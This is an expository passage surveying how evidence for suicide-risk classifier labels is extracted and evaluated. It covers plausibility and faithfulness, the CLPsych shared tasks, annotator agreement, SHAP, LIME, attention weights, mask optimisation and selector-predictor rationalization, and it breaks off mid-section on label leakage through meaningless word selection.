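# Evidence for a text classifier's risk label: how highlights and summaries are extracted and scored

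## What it means to give evidence for a risk label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. When the categories are degrees of danger, such as low, moderate and high, the output is a risk label. Researchers have worked on classifiers for suicide risk for close to a decade, mostly with posts from online forums, where people write about distress that they may never have discussed at a clinic. Human experts can assign the same labels by reading the same posts, and classifiers usually learn from labels that people assigned.

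A clinician who receives a post marked "moderate risk" without any evidence must read the whole post to find out why. Evidence for the label is meant to shorten that work, and it comes in two forms. A highlight is a span of words copied from the text. An evidence summary is a short new text that draws the evidence together, often from several posts by the same person. Research papers usually call the highlighted part of a text a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked such passages, defines rationales as snippets that support outputs.

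Consider an invented post, whose author an expert has placed at moderate risk:

> I have not slept properly for weeks. Nobody would notice if I were gone. My sister calls every Sunday and that helps.

An obvious highlight is "Nobody would notice if I were gone", and "not slept properly for weeks" is a reasonable second. A summary might read: "The writer describes weeks of poor sleep and a belief that nobody would miss them. They mention no plan, and weekly calls from a sister give some support." Unlike a copied passage, a summary can report that the writer doesn't mention something, such as a plan, but it can also add claims the text doesn't support, such as that the writer lives alone.

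The sentence about the sister is harder to place because it points towards lower risk. It still counts as evidence, since the label is "moderate" and the sister's calls are part of the reason it is no higher. Evidence for a middle category can include reasons against the categories above and below it, so a reader who looks only for signs of danger would wrongly leave this sentence out.

Someone who asks for the evidence behind this label could be asking one of three questions. The first is what in the text supports the label. The answer depends on what the post says and what "moderate" means, and would exist even if no classifier had processed the post. The second is what the classifier used, which is a fact about its computation. It might have relied mainly on the word "weeks" because that word happened to be common among moderate-risk users in its training data. The third is what an expert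 would mark, which we can find out by giving the post to experts.

The same highlight can be a good answer to some of these questions and a bad answer to another. Suppose a program highlights "Nobody would notice if I were gone" when the classifier relied on "weeks". The highlighted sentence supports the label, and an expert would probably mark it too, but it doesn't show what the classifier relied on. Highlighting "weeks" would show this accurately. No clinician would accept that word as a reason for the label, but the highlight would be useful to whoever maintains the classifier because it exposes a fault. An expert may also miss evidence in the text, such as the sentence about sleep.

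### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two of these properties have names in the literature. Plausibility is how far the evidence agrees with what people would mark or accept. Faithfulness is how far the evidence reflects what the classifier used to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished how convincing an interpretation is to humans from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and criticized many authors for conflating the two or not saying which they meant. There is no separate term for whether the text really supports the label. Researchers generally use expert marks as a proxy for this, which is reasonable as long as the experts are right and thorough.

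An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to write a text for each of the classifier's decisions. The component learns how people justify such decisions, but its output need not reflect the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to mistake plausibility for faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an interpretation and believes that the interpretation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may then be the worst possible outcome. Similarly, a clinician could see a sensible highlight, conclude that the classifier processes posts much as clinicians do, and trust it on a later post that it mislabels because of the word "weeks".

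*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a later 2020 paper by the same two authors, sharpened the definition. It calls an interpretation plausible if it is convincing as support for the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the interpretation is faithful. Correctness matters here because a risk label can be wrong and still seem well supported. If the expert had labelled the invented post "high" by mistake, "Nobody would notice if I were gone" would still look like decent evidence.

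Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge whether an interpretation is faithful, even though they can judge whether it is plausible. If people could tell whether an interpretation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. Expert highlights can't measure faithfulness either, because they reflect what the model should have done, while a faithful account of a wrong prediction has to show the wrong reasons.

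Highlights that help users make better decisions do not necessarily show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

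DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction. They measure plausibility by agreement with human rationales, which does not show whether the model relied on those passages. To measure faithfulness, they remove the highlighted words and record how far the model's confidence falls. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy and the assumptions behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different proxies can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

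### The CLPsych 2024 task

The largest part of the work on evidence for suicide risk labels comes from shared tasks, competitions in which organisers give every team the same data and score all output the same way. The Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych) has run several. In earlier editions, teams had to produce labels or identify changes in a person's state over time, while in 2024 they had to provide evidence. In *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) explain that detecting a person at risk meets only part of the need, because knowing why the person's text raised a flag would help whoever evaluates the case or intervenes.

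Each team received Reddit users' posts from the forum r/SuicideWatch, together with a risk label of low, moderate or high for each user. Task A was to highlight the relevant phrases in each post. Task B was to summarize all of a user's posts in at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The teams saw the expected highlights and summary for only one user, so they had almost nothing to train on. The data agreement barred them from sending posts to outside companies, so they could use only language models that ran on their own machines. Of the 23 teams that registered, 15 submitted results.

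The task used existing labels from the dataset of Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), described in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. Experts read everything that a user had posted in the forum and chose between no, low, moderate and severe risk. Severe risk, which the 2024 instructions call "high", differs from moderate risk mainly in being imminent or at crisis level.

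A system in the 2024 task therefore did not have to decide how much risk a person was in. It received a label that an expert had assigned, such as "moderate", and looked for passages to support it. Faithfulness in the usual sense does not apply here, because the system makes no risk decision that its highlights could reflect or misreport. Some teams did train small classifiers and extract the phrases that mattered most to them, but those phrases describe the teams' classifiers, which the experts did not use to assign the labels. The systems also could not dispute a label, so if an expert mislabelled a user, they still had to find passages that supported the mistake.

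In their ethics statement, Chim and colleagues write that the task "cannot make any claims about the potential evidence providing explanations for suicidal risk", and that the summaries do not explain the risk either. They hope later research will establish causal links between evidence and suicidality, and they want a human expert to review any system output. This caution is warranted because "Nobody would notice if I were gone" can justify rating the invented post as moderate, but a clinician cannot learn from it why the writer came to feel this way, or how well the sentence predicts what they will do. The data are also self-reports from people who chose to write in one English-language forum.

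*The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent competition in which participants are not given the risk level. They must predict it and return the evidence for it, including protective factors such as social support. The levels differ from those of CLPsych. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines four: "indicator" means no explicit mention of suicide, "ideation" an explicit suicidal expression without a plan, "behavior" such an expression together with self-harm or a plan, and "attempt" a recent or past attempt. According to *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), the annotators of this data chose a level for each post and then marked the words that supported it, so the marks justify a decision made in the same annotation process.

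What counts as evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. The training data contain 1,635 posts and 1,833 marked phrases. Shelat and colleagues found that every post above the lowest level has at least one marked phrase, while 588 of the 611 posts at the lowest level have none. The invented post never mentions suicide outright, so on the cup's scale it could well count as "indicator", and its reference evidence would then most likely be empty. The sister's calls would go into a separate output, a list of 24 risk and protective factors, and would not be highlighted.

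Predicting the label and the evidence together does not make the evidence faithful. In Feng and colleagues' system, ten adapted language models vote on the risk level, and five others, adapted separately, copy out the evidence phrases. Shelat and colleagues pass the predicted level to a separate group of seven models that mark the evidence words. In both systems, the evidence may fit the label very well, but the models that select it had no part in choosing the label.

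### Making the reference evidence

To score the 2024 submissions, the organisers needed highlights and summaries written by people. Chim and colleagues started with the 245 users whom experts had rated and removed the 36 at no risk, which left 209 users with 332 posts. From these they selected 125 users with 162 posts. They excluded users whose posts were very short or who had more than three posts, and prioritised severe cases, then moderate ones. The final set has 38 of the 44 available users at severe risk, 74 at moderate risk and only 13 of the 50 at low risk, so it is a poor source for learning what evidence for low risk looks like. Task B was about combining evidence across posts, but 93 of the 125 users had only one post.

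Two graduate students in a clinical psychology training programme at Bar-Ilan University in Israel annotated the data. They read each user's posts, highlighted the spans that supported the existing label, and wrote a short summary that combined the highlights with related clinical observations. Their guidelines drew on the clinical literature about suicide risk and directed them to six aspects, which the organisers also gave to the teams.

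| Aspect | What the annotators looked for | In the invented post |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Feelings the person discloses, from sadness to unbearable psychological pain | No emotion named, though the second sentence suggests loneliness |
| Cognitions | Thoughts about suicide, how often they come, any intent or plan | "Nobody would notice if I were gone", on a cautious reading |
| Behaviour and motivation | Acts related to suicide, ability to handle stress, motives behind a wish to be dead | Nothing stated |
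| Interpersonal and social support | Stable relationships, feelings towards significant others | The sister's weekly calls, and the belief that nobody would notice |
| Mental health issues | Diagnoses associated with suicide, earlier self-harm or attempts | Poor sleep, at most as a hint |
| Context and additional risk factors | Social and economic circumstances, suicidal behaviour by others, chronic illness | Nothing stated |

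A senior clinical psychologist supervised two rounds of training. In each round, the students annotated posts independently and the organisers compared the results by hand. Disagreements were dealt with at a meeting, and the students then revised their annotations and moved on to new posts. Training continued until both students were catching the most important phrases and their summaries were consistent with each other.

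The students, like the systems, were justifying labels that other people had assigned. Their highlights show what two trained readers could find to support "moderate" once they knew that was the label. The experts of 2018 may have based their labels on other passages.

### Agreement on 13 items

Chim and colleagues report an agreement of .96 in relaxed F1 on the 13 items that both students annotated. This score looks close to perfect, but it needs some explanation.

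Agreement on highlights is hard to define because two people can pick out the same sentence but choose different first and last words. The F1 approach treats one annotator's spans as the reference and the other's as predictions. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match some reference span, recall is the share of reference spans that match some predicted span, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). According to the paper on *RLIMS-P*, a text-mining tool for biology, swapping the annotators' roles only swaps precision and recall, so F1 stays the same. Strict F1 requires matching spans to have the same boundaries, while the relaxed F1 that the CLPsych organisers use requires only one token of overlap.

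Suppose one annotator marks two spans in the invented post, "not slept properly for weeks" and "Nobody would notice if I were gone". A colleague marks three: "weeks", "if I were gone" and "My sister calls every Sunday". With the first annotator as reference, two of the colleague's three spans overlap a reference span, so precision is 2/3. They overlap both reference spans, so recall is 1. Relaxed F1 is therefore .80. Strict F1 is zero because no two spans have the same boundaries. Relaxed scoring also counts the single word "weeks" as a full match for a five-word phrase about sleep.

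How much the relaxed rule raises agreement depends on the material. *A clinical trials corpus annotated with UMLS entities*, in which annotators marked medical terms in texts about trials, reports agreement of 85.65% under the strict rule and 93.94% under the relaxed rule for 124 texts. The gap could easily be wider for passages in which someone describes their state of mind, because medical terms have fairly clear boundaries and these passages have much looser ones. A relaxed score of .96 is therefore good evidence that the two students looked at the same places in a post, but weak evidence that they would have copied out the same words.

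The sample is also small. Thirteen items are about a tenth of the users, or 8% of the posts. If each item carried equal weight, replacing one post on which the students agreed completely with one on which they marked entirely different passages would lower the result by almost .08. A proportional draw of 13 posts would include only one or two from low-risk users, where the signs are likely to be subtler and disagreement more likely. Agreement figures can also vary widely within one project. In the trials corpus, relaxed agreement was 86.10% on 12 abstracts and 95.61% on 70 trial announcements, although the two sets also differed in the type of text and in how many annotators checked them. The .96 is compatible with either excellent or merely decent agreement across the whole 2024 set.

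### One salient span per element

CLPsych changed its subject and its marking rule the following year. Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*, dropped the risk label and asked for evidence of "self-states", which are either adaptive (helping a person to function) or maladaptive (getting in the way). The *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* describes a further move in this direction, to changes in self-states over time, so the 2024 edition remains the one in the series about evidence for a supplied risk label.

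The 2025 annotators, two Master's students in clinical psychology, broke each self-state down into elements: affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. They divided behaviour and cognition further by whether they concerned the self or other people. They marked only the most salient span for each element they found. In the invented post, they might have taken "Nobody would notice if I were gone" as the maladaptive cognition about others and "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" as adaptive. If the writer had expressed the same belief in two more sentences, the annotators would still have marked only one of the three.

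Agreement was far lower than in 2024. On 23 posts that both students annotated, relaxed F1 was .56 overall, .58 for maladaptive spans and .51 for adaptive ones. Tseriotou and colleagues attribute the drop to the broader task. Two other differences probably contributed. The 2025 annotators had no agreed label to guide them towards particular passages, and they could choose only one when several sentences expressed the same thing, so two careful readers could disagree completely.

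The rule also means that an unmarked passage may still be evidence. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough to justify the output, from comprehensive ones, which include all of the supporting evidence. Marks under the 2025 rule are deliberately not comprehensive. A system can correctly highlight the second-best sentence for an element and match nothing in the reference evidence. Tseriotou and colleagues cite this as a reason for ranking systems by how much of the reference evidence they recover, with no penalty in the main score for extra highlights. DeYoung and colleagues found the same problem in older datasets and, for three of them, commissioned new annotation that marked all of the supporting evidence in at least part of the test data.

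## Finding evidence in the features a classifier relies on

Teams in the 2024 CLPsych task had only one example of expert highlights, which was not enough to train a program to highlight, but they had enough risk labels to train a classifier. Some teams therefore trained one, measured which words or phrases changed its output most, and submitted the passages containing them. Sandu, Mihailescu and Nisioi (2024) built the simplest version in *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts*, and most of it can be worked through by hand.

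### From posts to weighted phrases

The pipeline first turns each post into numbers. It splits the post into words, ignores punctuation, and lists every run of two, three or four consecutive words. The 22 words of the invented post produce 60 such phrases, including "were gone", "if I were gone" and "weeks nobody", which spans a full stop. Single words are not on the list, so "weeks" can influence this classifier only as part of a phrase such as "for weeks".

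Each phrase then gets a tf-idf value (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is high when the phrase is common in the post and rare in the others. Under the team's settings, a phrase that occurs c times in a post counts as 1 + ln c, so three occurrences count as about 2.1. The program multiplies this by ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1, where N is the number of posts in the training data and n is the number that contain the phrase. With 186 posts, the multiplier is about 5.5 for a phrase found in one post and 2.1 for a phrase found in 60. By default, the software library the team used then rescales each post's values so that their squares add up to one, which keeps long posts from getting larger numbers than short ones.

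A logistic regression classifier multiplies each phrase's value x by a weight w, then adds up the results and a constant. The total is the log-odds of risk, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of risk to the probability of no risk. A total of zero means the two are equally likely. Training sets the weights, and phrases more typical of posts with risk labels tend to get positive ones. Sandu and colleagues used labels from crowd workers and merged low, moderate and severe risk into one class, with "no risk" as the other.

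### Scoring a phrase with Shapley values

A phrase with a large weight isn't necessarily evidence in a particular post, because it may be missing from the post or too common across all posts to set this one apart. To score phrases post by post, the team used SHAP, a method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP is based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the classifier's output among them.

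Write v(S) for the output we would expect if we knew only the features in a set S. Adding feature i to that set changes the expected output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of this change over every set S of the other features, where M is the total number of features:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorial factor is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "were gone" alone raises the log-odds by 0.3, "nobody would notice" alone by 0.1, and the two together by 1.0. "Were gone" contributes 0.3 if we add it first and 0.9 if we add it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The same calculation gives "nobody would notice" 0.4. Together, the phrases raise the log-odds by 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each phrase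 gets half of that extra amount.

The two values add up to 1.0. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, which means that the scores sum to the difference between the output for this input and a baseline. They also require that a feature absent from their simplified representation gets no credit, and that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

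Calculating them directly is hopeless for most texts. Even the 60 phrases of the invented post can form more than a billion billion sets. For a linear classifier, however, the formula becomes very short if we assume that the features are independent:

s = w(x − m)

Here m is the average value of the phrase across all posts. The table applies the formula to the running example, with invented weights and values.

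| Phrase | Weight w | Value in this post x | Average value m | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "were gone" | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.50 |
| "that helps" | −1.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| "looking forward" | −1.5 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.06 |

"Were gone" adds 0.50 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of risk by about 1.65. "That helps" subtracts 0.18 and multiplies them by about 0.84. The third phrase does not occur in the post at all, but it still has a score, because the average post contains a little of it and its absence counts slightly towards risk. No highlight can show this. (The condition on absent features doesn't rule it out, because here a value of zero is itself information about the post.)

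A program that highlights only the phrases with the highest scores would also leave out "that helps", which is part of the evidence for "moderate". A program can easily keep the negative scores too. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used a similar classifier to check a large language model's explanations, and kept separate lists of the features that supported and contradicted each label. Explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting features and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong answers did. Patil's score is w × x, which would give "were gone" 0.60 and "that helps" −0.30. This score compares the post with one that contains neither phrase, while SHAP compares it with the average post.

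The independence assumption fits overlapping phrases badly, because any post that contains "if I were gone" also contains "were gone". Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. In this pipeline, s still correctly describes what the classifier adds for each phrase, but the ranking can mislead. If training splits the weight of one idea among "were gone", "I were gone" and "if I were gone", each may rank below an unrelated phrase whose weight is not split.

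### From a phrase to a passage

"Were gone" is too short to be useful to a clinician, so the pipeline finds each high-scoring phrase in the original post and expands it. It can either keep up to 14 words on each side, stopping at the sentence boundary, or take the whole sentence. Both options give "Nobody would notice if I were gone" for the invented post, because only five words precede the phrase. They differ only in sentences with more than 14 words on one side of the phrase.

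Expansion makes the highlight readable, but it also adds words that played no part in the selection. The pipeline selected "Nobody would notice if I were gone" because of only two of its seven words, "were gone". Some of the others may have no weight, since a new post will contain many three- and four-word phrases that never occurred in the training posts. The weight for "were gone" would be the same in "By the time I got to the shop the tomatoes were gone", and the pipeline could highlight that sentence just as readily. But a reader who sees the first sentence highlighted will naturally assume that the classifier used its meaning, that the writer would not be missed.

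The classifier can therefore account for an interaction between words only if they appear in a run of at most four consecutive words that also occurred in training. If the post had ended with "and that helps, or it used to", the phrase "that helps" would still lower the log-odds. The calculation would not connect it to the retraction that follows unless training had produced a weight for a phrase such as "helps or it used".

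This simplicity makes the method fast. On a server with seven processor cores, the pipeline trained the classifier and produced highlights and summaries for all 125 users in under 60 seconds, using sentences copied from the posts as summaries. The team's language model, a compressed version of OpenHermes 2.5, took 3.5 hours on the same machine, partly because it ran eight times on every post to collect more highlights. A clinic or research group that can't send its data to an outside company could run the faster method on an ordinary processor in about a minute.

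### Good highlights from a poor classifier

Sandu and colleagues' classifier was poor at predicting risk. They tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy was between .82 and .86, but balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it got right in each class, was .5. A program that labels every post "some risk" would also score .5, because it gets all of one class right and none of the other. The team confirms that its classifiers tended to predict only the larger class. Even so, whole sentences chosen with the smallest version, trained on 186 posts, ranked third among the 15 teams on the task's main measure for highlights.

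The classifier may have sensible weights even if it gives every post the same label. If the constant is high enough, every post's total is above zero, regardless of how the phrases rank. "Were gone" could then deserve to rank above "every Sunday" even though the label carries no information. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure the ranking, so it can't rule this out.

I find a less flattering explanation more convincing on the team's own numbers, though "convincing" is about as far as they go.

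Training on the full set of crowd-labelled posts, or adding the expert-labelled ones, left the recall of the windowed highlights at about .92. If this recall depended mainly on the learned weights, more data would probably have raised it. The posts come from a forum about suicide, and Sandu and colleagues note that they contain strong signals, so many sentences in them would pass as evidence. The selected sentences were also longer than the rest and richer in pronouns and verbs, as one would expect of sentences in which people describe their own state. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences of similar length would help to show whether the high recall is due to the learned weights or to the amount of evidence in the posts, but the team does not report one.

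Another problem is that a classifier trained to separate no risk from any risk produces scores for only that distinction. A score of +0.50 for "were gone" is evidence that the writer is at some risk, but it doesn't help distinguish moderate risk from high risk. The highlighting step doesn't use the expert's label either, so the pipeline would have returned the same highlights if the expert had rated the invented post "low" or "high".

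A classifier with separate weights for each level could address this. A phrase's score for moderate against high would be its moderate weight minus its high weight, multiplied by (x − m). If "were gone" had a weight of 2.0 for moderate and 2.3 for high, again invented, its score would be −0.3 × 0.25, or about −0.08. The phrase would be evidence of risk but also slight evidence that "moderate" is too low. Such a classifier would be harder to train well, since the levels differ more subtly from each other than from no risk.

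### Hiding words from a neural classifier

Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, trained on all four levels. They adapted MentalRoBERTa, a neural language model previously trained partly on posts from mental health forums. It processes each word in the context of the others, unlike a list of weighted phrases, so "or it used to" can change the effect of "that helps". The best version reached 51% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 25%. That figure may be too high, because they split the data by post and not by user, so posts by one person could appear in both training and test data.

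The short formula does not work for a neural network, so SHAP hides parts of the text, runs the classifier again and records how the output changes. Preiss and Chen used a variant that hides whole groups of neighbouring words, which needs far fewer runs than trying every combination. It allows for interactions between words, but still reports one number per word or phrase. If "helps" and "used to" both get credit, a reader can't tell from the numbers that one cancels the other.

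Scoring words separately also leaves gaps in phrases. When SHAP selected "feeling" and "hopeless" in "feeling so hopeless", the team added "so" if it contributed little to other risk levels. They then removed phrases with only one content word. They checked 136 highlights by hand and judged 88% acceptable, but many contained fragments of neighbouring sentences or broke off mid-thought. Preiss and Chen suggest extending highlights to complete sentences, but this would again include words that the scores did not select.

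LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also hides words, but fits a linear model to the results. It makes many copies of a text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. The linear model is fitted to predict the classifier's output from which words are present, with more weight given to copies closer to the original. The linear model may use only a limited number of words, and those with the largest weights become the explanation.

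LIME thus assumes that the effects of words add up close to this text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this form may exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They point out that one can measure how well the linear model fits and show the result to the user. Lundberg and Lee later showed that the same kind of fit produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way. LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb and does not guarantee that the scores add up to the output.

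In LIME's best-known example, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations showed that it was a bad classifier because it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Expanding the highlight from "Posting" to the sentence around it might well have hidden the classifier's reliance on that word.

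### Attention weights

Many neural classifiers already calculate a number for each word that could be used as a score. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight, where the weights sum to one, and passes a weighted average to the rest of the network. *Detecting Suicide Risk Patterns using Hierarchical Attention Networks with Large Language Models* (Koushik, Vishruth M and Anand Kumar M, 2024) used such weights to choose highlights for the 2024 task. Its network has one attention layer for words and another for sentences.

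Researchers have disputed whether these weights explain anything since 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's input and how much the output changes when the word is removed. Like Koushik and colleagues, they used a BiLSTM, a network that processes text in both directions. On the text classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and sensitivity was between .08 and .47, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words identically. With a simpler network that processes every word separately, it was between .65 and .81.

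In a BiLSTM, the numbers that reach the attention layer for each word also carry information about the surrounding words, so weight on one position is not necessarily weight on the word there. In one negative film review, the network put most attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for it.

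In a reply titled *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without training a network that would produce them. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another does not refute it. They first tested whether attention mattered at all, since it can hardly explain a classifier that performs as well without it. When they gave every word equal weight, F1 fell only from .964 to .960 for classifying news articles, but from .775 to .706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records.

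Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of .905, compared with .863 for equal weights and .700 for weights from a network trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and did not contest them. Those results matter more for highlighting, because a user who sees a highlighted word will probably assume that the prediction depended on it, and attention in a BiLSTM is a weak guide to whether it did.

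Later work has not settled the matter in general. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the words that received the most attention in seven language models against random sets of the same size. For one model on one task, the high-attention words won 86% of comparisons when the other words were deleted, but only 43% when the other words were replaced with words from other texts. Attention may not match human judgement either. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that training can make the weights more plausible without loss of accuracy, but that deep mixing of context makes them less plausible. Koushik and colleagues report neither their classifier's accuracy nor a test with equal weights, so there is little basis for assuming that their highlights show what the classifier used.

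### Optimising a mask over the whole text

All of these methods score words first and assemble passages afterwards. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the passages directly. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, 0 replaces it with an uninformative padding token, and values in between blend the two. The program then adjusts all the values together, over hundreds of runs of the classifier, to meet four aims:

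- the classifier should be confident in the label when it processes the kept text
- it should not be confident in the label when it processes the remainder
- the kept text should be short
- neighbouring words should have similar mask values

The program evaluates the whole selection at once and doesn't assume that the effects of words add up, so it can keep "that helps" and "or it used to" together if the classifier's output depends on the combination. It is less suited to a link between two distant words because it assumes that useful evidence comes in continuous stretches. The selection also doesn't show whether one of its words strengthens or reverses another.

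Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked the evidence for a positive or negative verdict. They counted a human-marked passage as found if its overlap with a predicted passage was more than half of the text the two covered together. On this measure MaRC had an F1 of .163, against .079 for Shapley values and .076 for LIME. MaRC's score fell to .091 without its preference for similar neighbouring values, which shows that much of its advantage comes from favouring continuous text. Shapley values did better when the test was how far the classifier's confidence fell after the selected words were removed. Even the best agreement with human-marked passages was low, although the classifier's training had not included any.

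Like Sandu and colleagues' expansion to a sentence, MaRC's preference for continuous text produces something people can read. In MaRC, though, the classifier processes the added words during the search, and the program can drop them if they weaken the result. The search is slow, taking two to three minutes per explanation for a medium-sized language model on modern hardware, so the 162 posts of the 2024 test set would need roughly five to eight hours.

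## Models trained to select evidence

MaRC has to run a new search for every text because the classifier it explains was not built to show its evidence. The alternative is to train a model that selects evidence as part of making its prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the design that most later work builds on. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor must assign the label from those words alone. The predictor does not receive the other words, so there is no need to estimate afterwards whether it used them.

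### The selector and the predictor

The selector (Lei and colleagues call it the generator) processes the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. It then draws a mask z, in which zₜ is 1 if word t is selected and 0 if not. The predictor processes only the selected words. For a text x with the correct label y, a mask has this cost:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖predictor(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

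The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts how often the mask switches between selected and unselected words, so scattered words cost more than a phrase. Training adjusts both models to make the expected cost as small as possible across the training texts:

minimise Σ over (x, y) of E[cost(z, x, y)], with z drawn from the selector's probabilities for x

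Only the labels come from people. Nobody has to mark any evidence, which is the main attraction of the design.

In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Selecting "Nobody would notice if I were gone" in the invented post then adds a penalty of 11λ₁, made up of 7λ₁ for its words and 4λ₁ for its two switches. Seven isolated words from the middle of the post would add 35λ₁. Also selecting "not slept properly for weeks" adds only another 5λ₁, because that phrase ends exactly where the next sentence begins, but this improves the objective only if it reduces the prediction error by more than 5λ₁. If the second sentence is enough to settle the label, the objective therefore favours leaving out the poor sleep, so the selected evidence can be sufficient without being complete.

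The first tests used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews dealt with which aspect. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. Selecting words by attention weight gave 81%, 88% and 65%. These results are good, but the test is easy because any word in a sentence about colour counts as correct, whether or not it supports the rating, and a review often covers each aspect in a single sentence. In a forum about suicide, almost every sentence is on the topic, and the selector would have to find the few that separate one risk level from another.

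### Why joint training is hard

The 22 words of the invented post allow more than four million masks, so training cannot add up the cost of every one. The choices are also discrete. A word is either in or out, and a small change to the selector's parameters usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, which gives ordinary gradient-based training nothing to follow. Lei and colleagues got around this by drawing a few masks for each text and averaging

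cost(z, x, y) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. Updates based on this average make cheap masks more likely and expensive ones less likely. The average is correct in the long run but noisy, since a handful of masks has to stand in for millions. According to Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, the method has high variance and is very sensitive to its settings.

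Many later systems use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each yes-or-no choice with a randomised value between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature controls how close these values are to 0 or 1. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes a version in which the predictor still receives a strict mask of zeros and ones, but the gradient is calculated as if the mask contained the values between 0 and 1. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the selector can try different selections early on but has to settle on one later.

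This provides a gradient but leaves what Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector learns which words matter from the predictor's errors, while the predictor learns only from the words the selector supplies. Both perform poorly at the start. If the predictor happens to become accurate on some uninformative word, its low error will train the selector to choose that word more often.

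### Labels hidden in meaningless words

In the most serious failure, the model still predicts accurately. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) illustrates this with a toy case that also works for the invented post. Suppose the selector returns only the first word of a post whenever the label should be "moderate", and only the last word whenever it should be "high". For the invented post, it returns "I". The predictor learns to infer the label from the word's position and is always right. The selection is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, so it satisfies the objective almost perfectly. The paper calls this degeneration. The selector has used the full text to classify the post itself, and its choice of word signals the label to the predictor.

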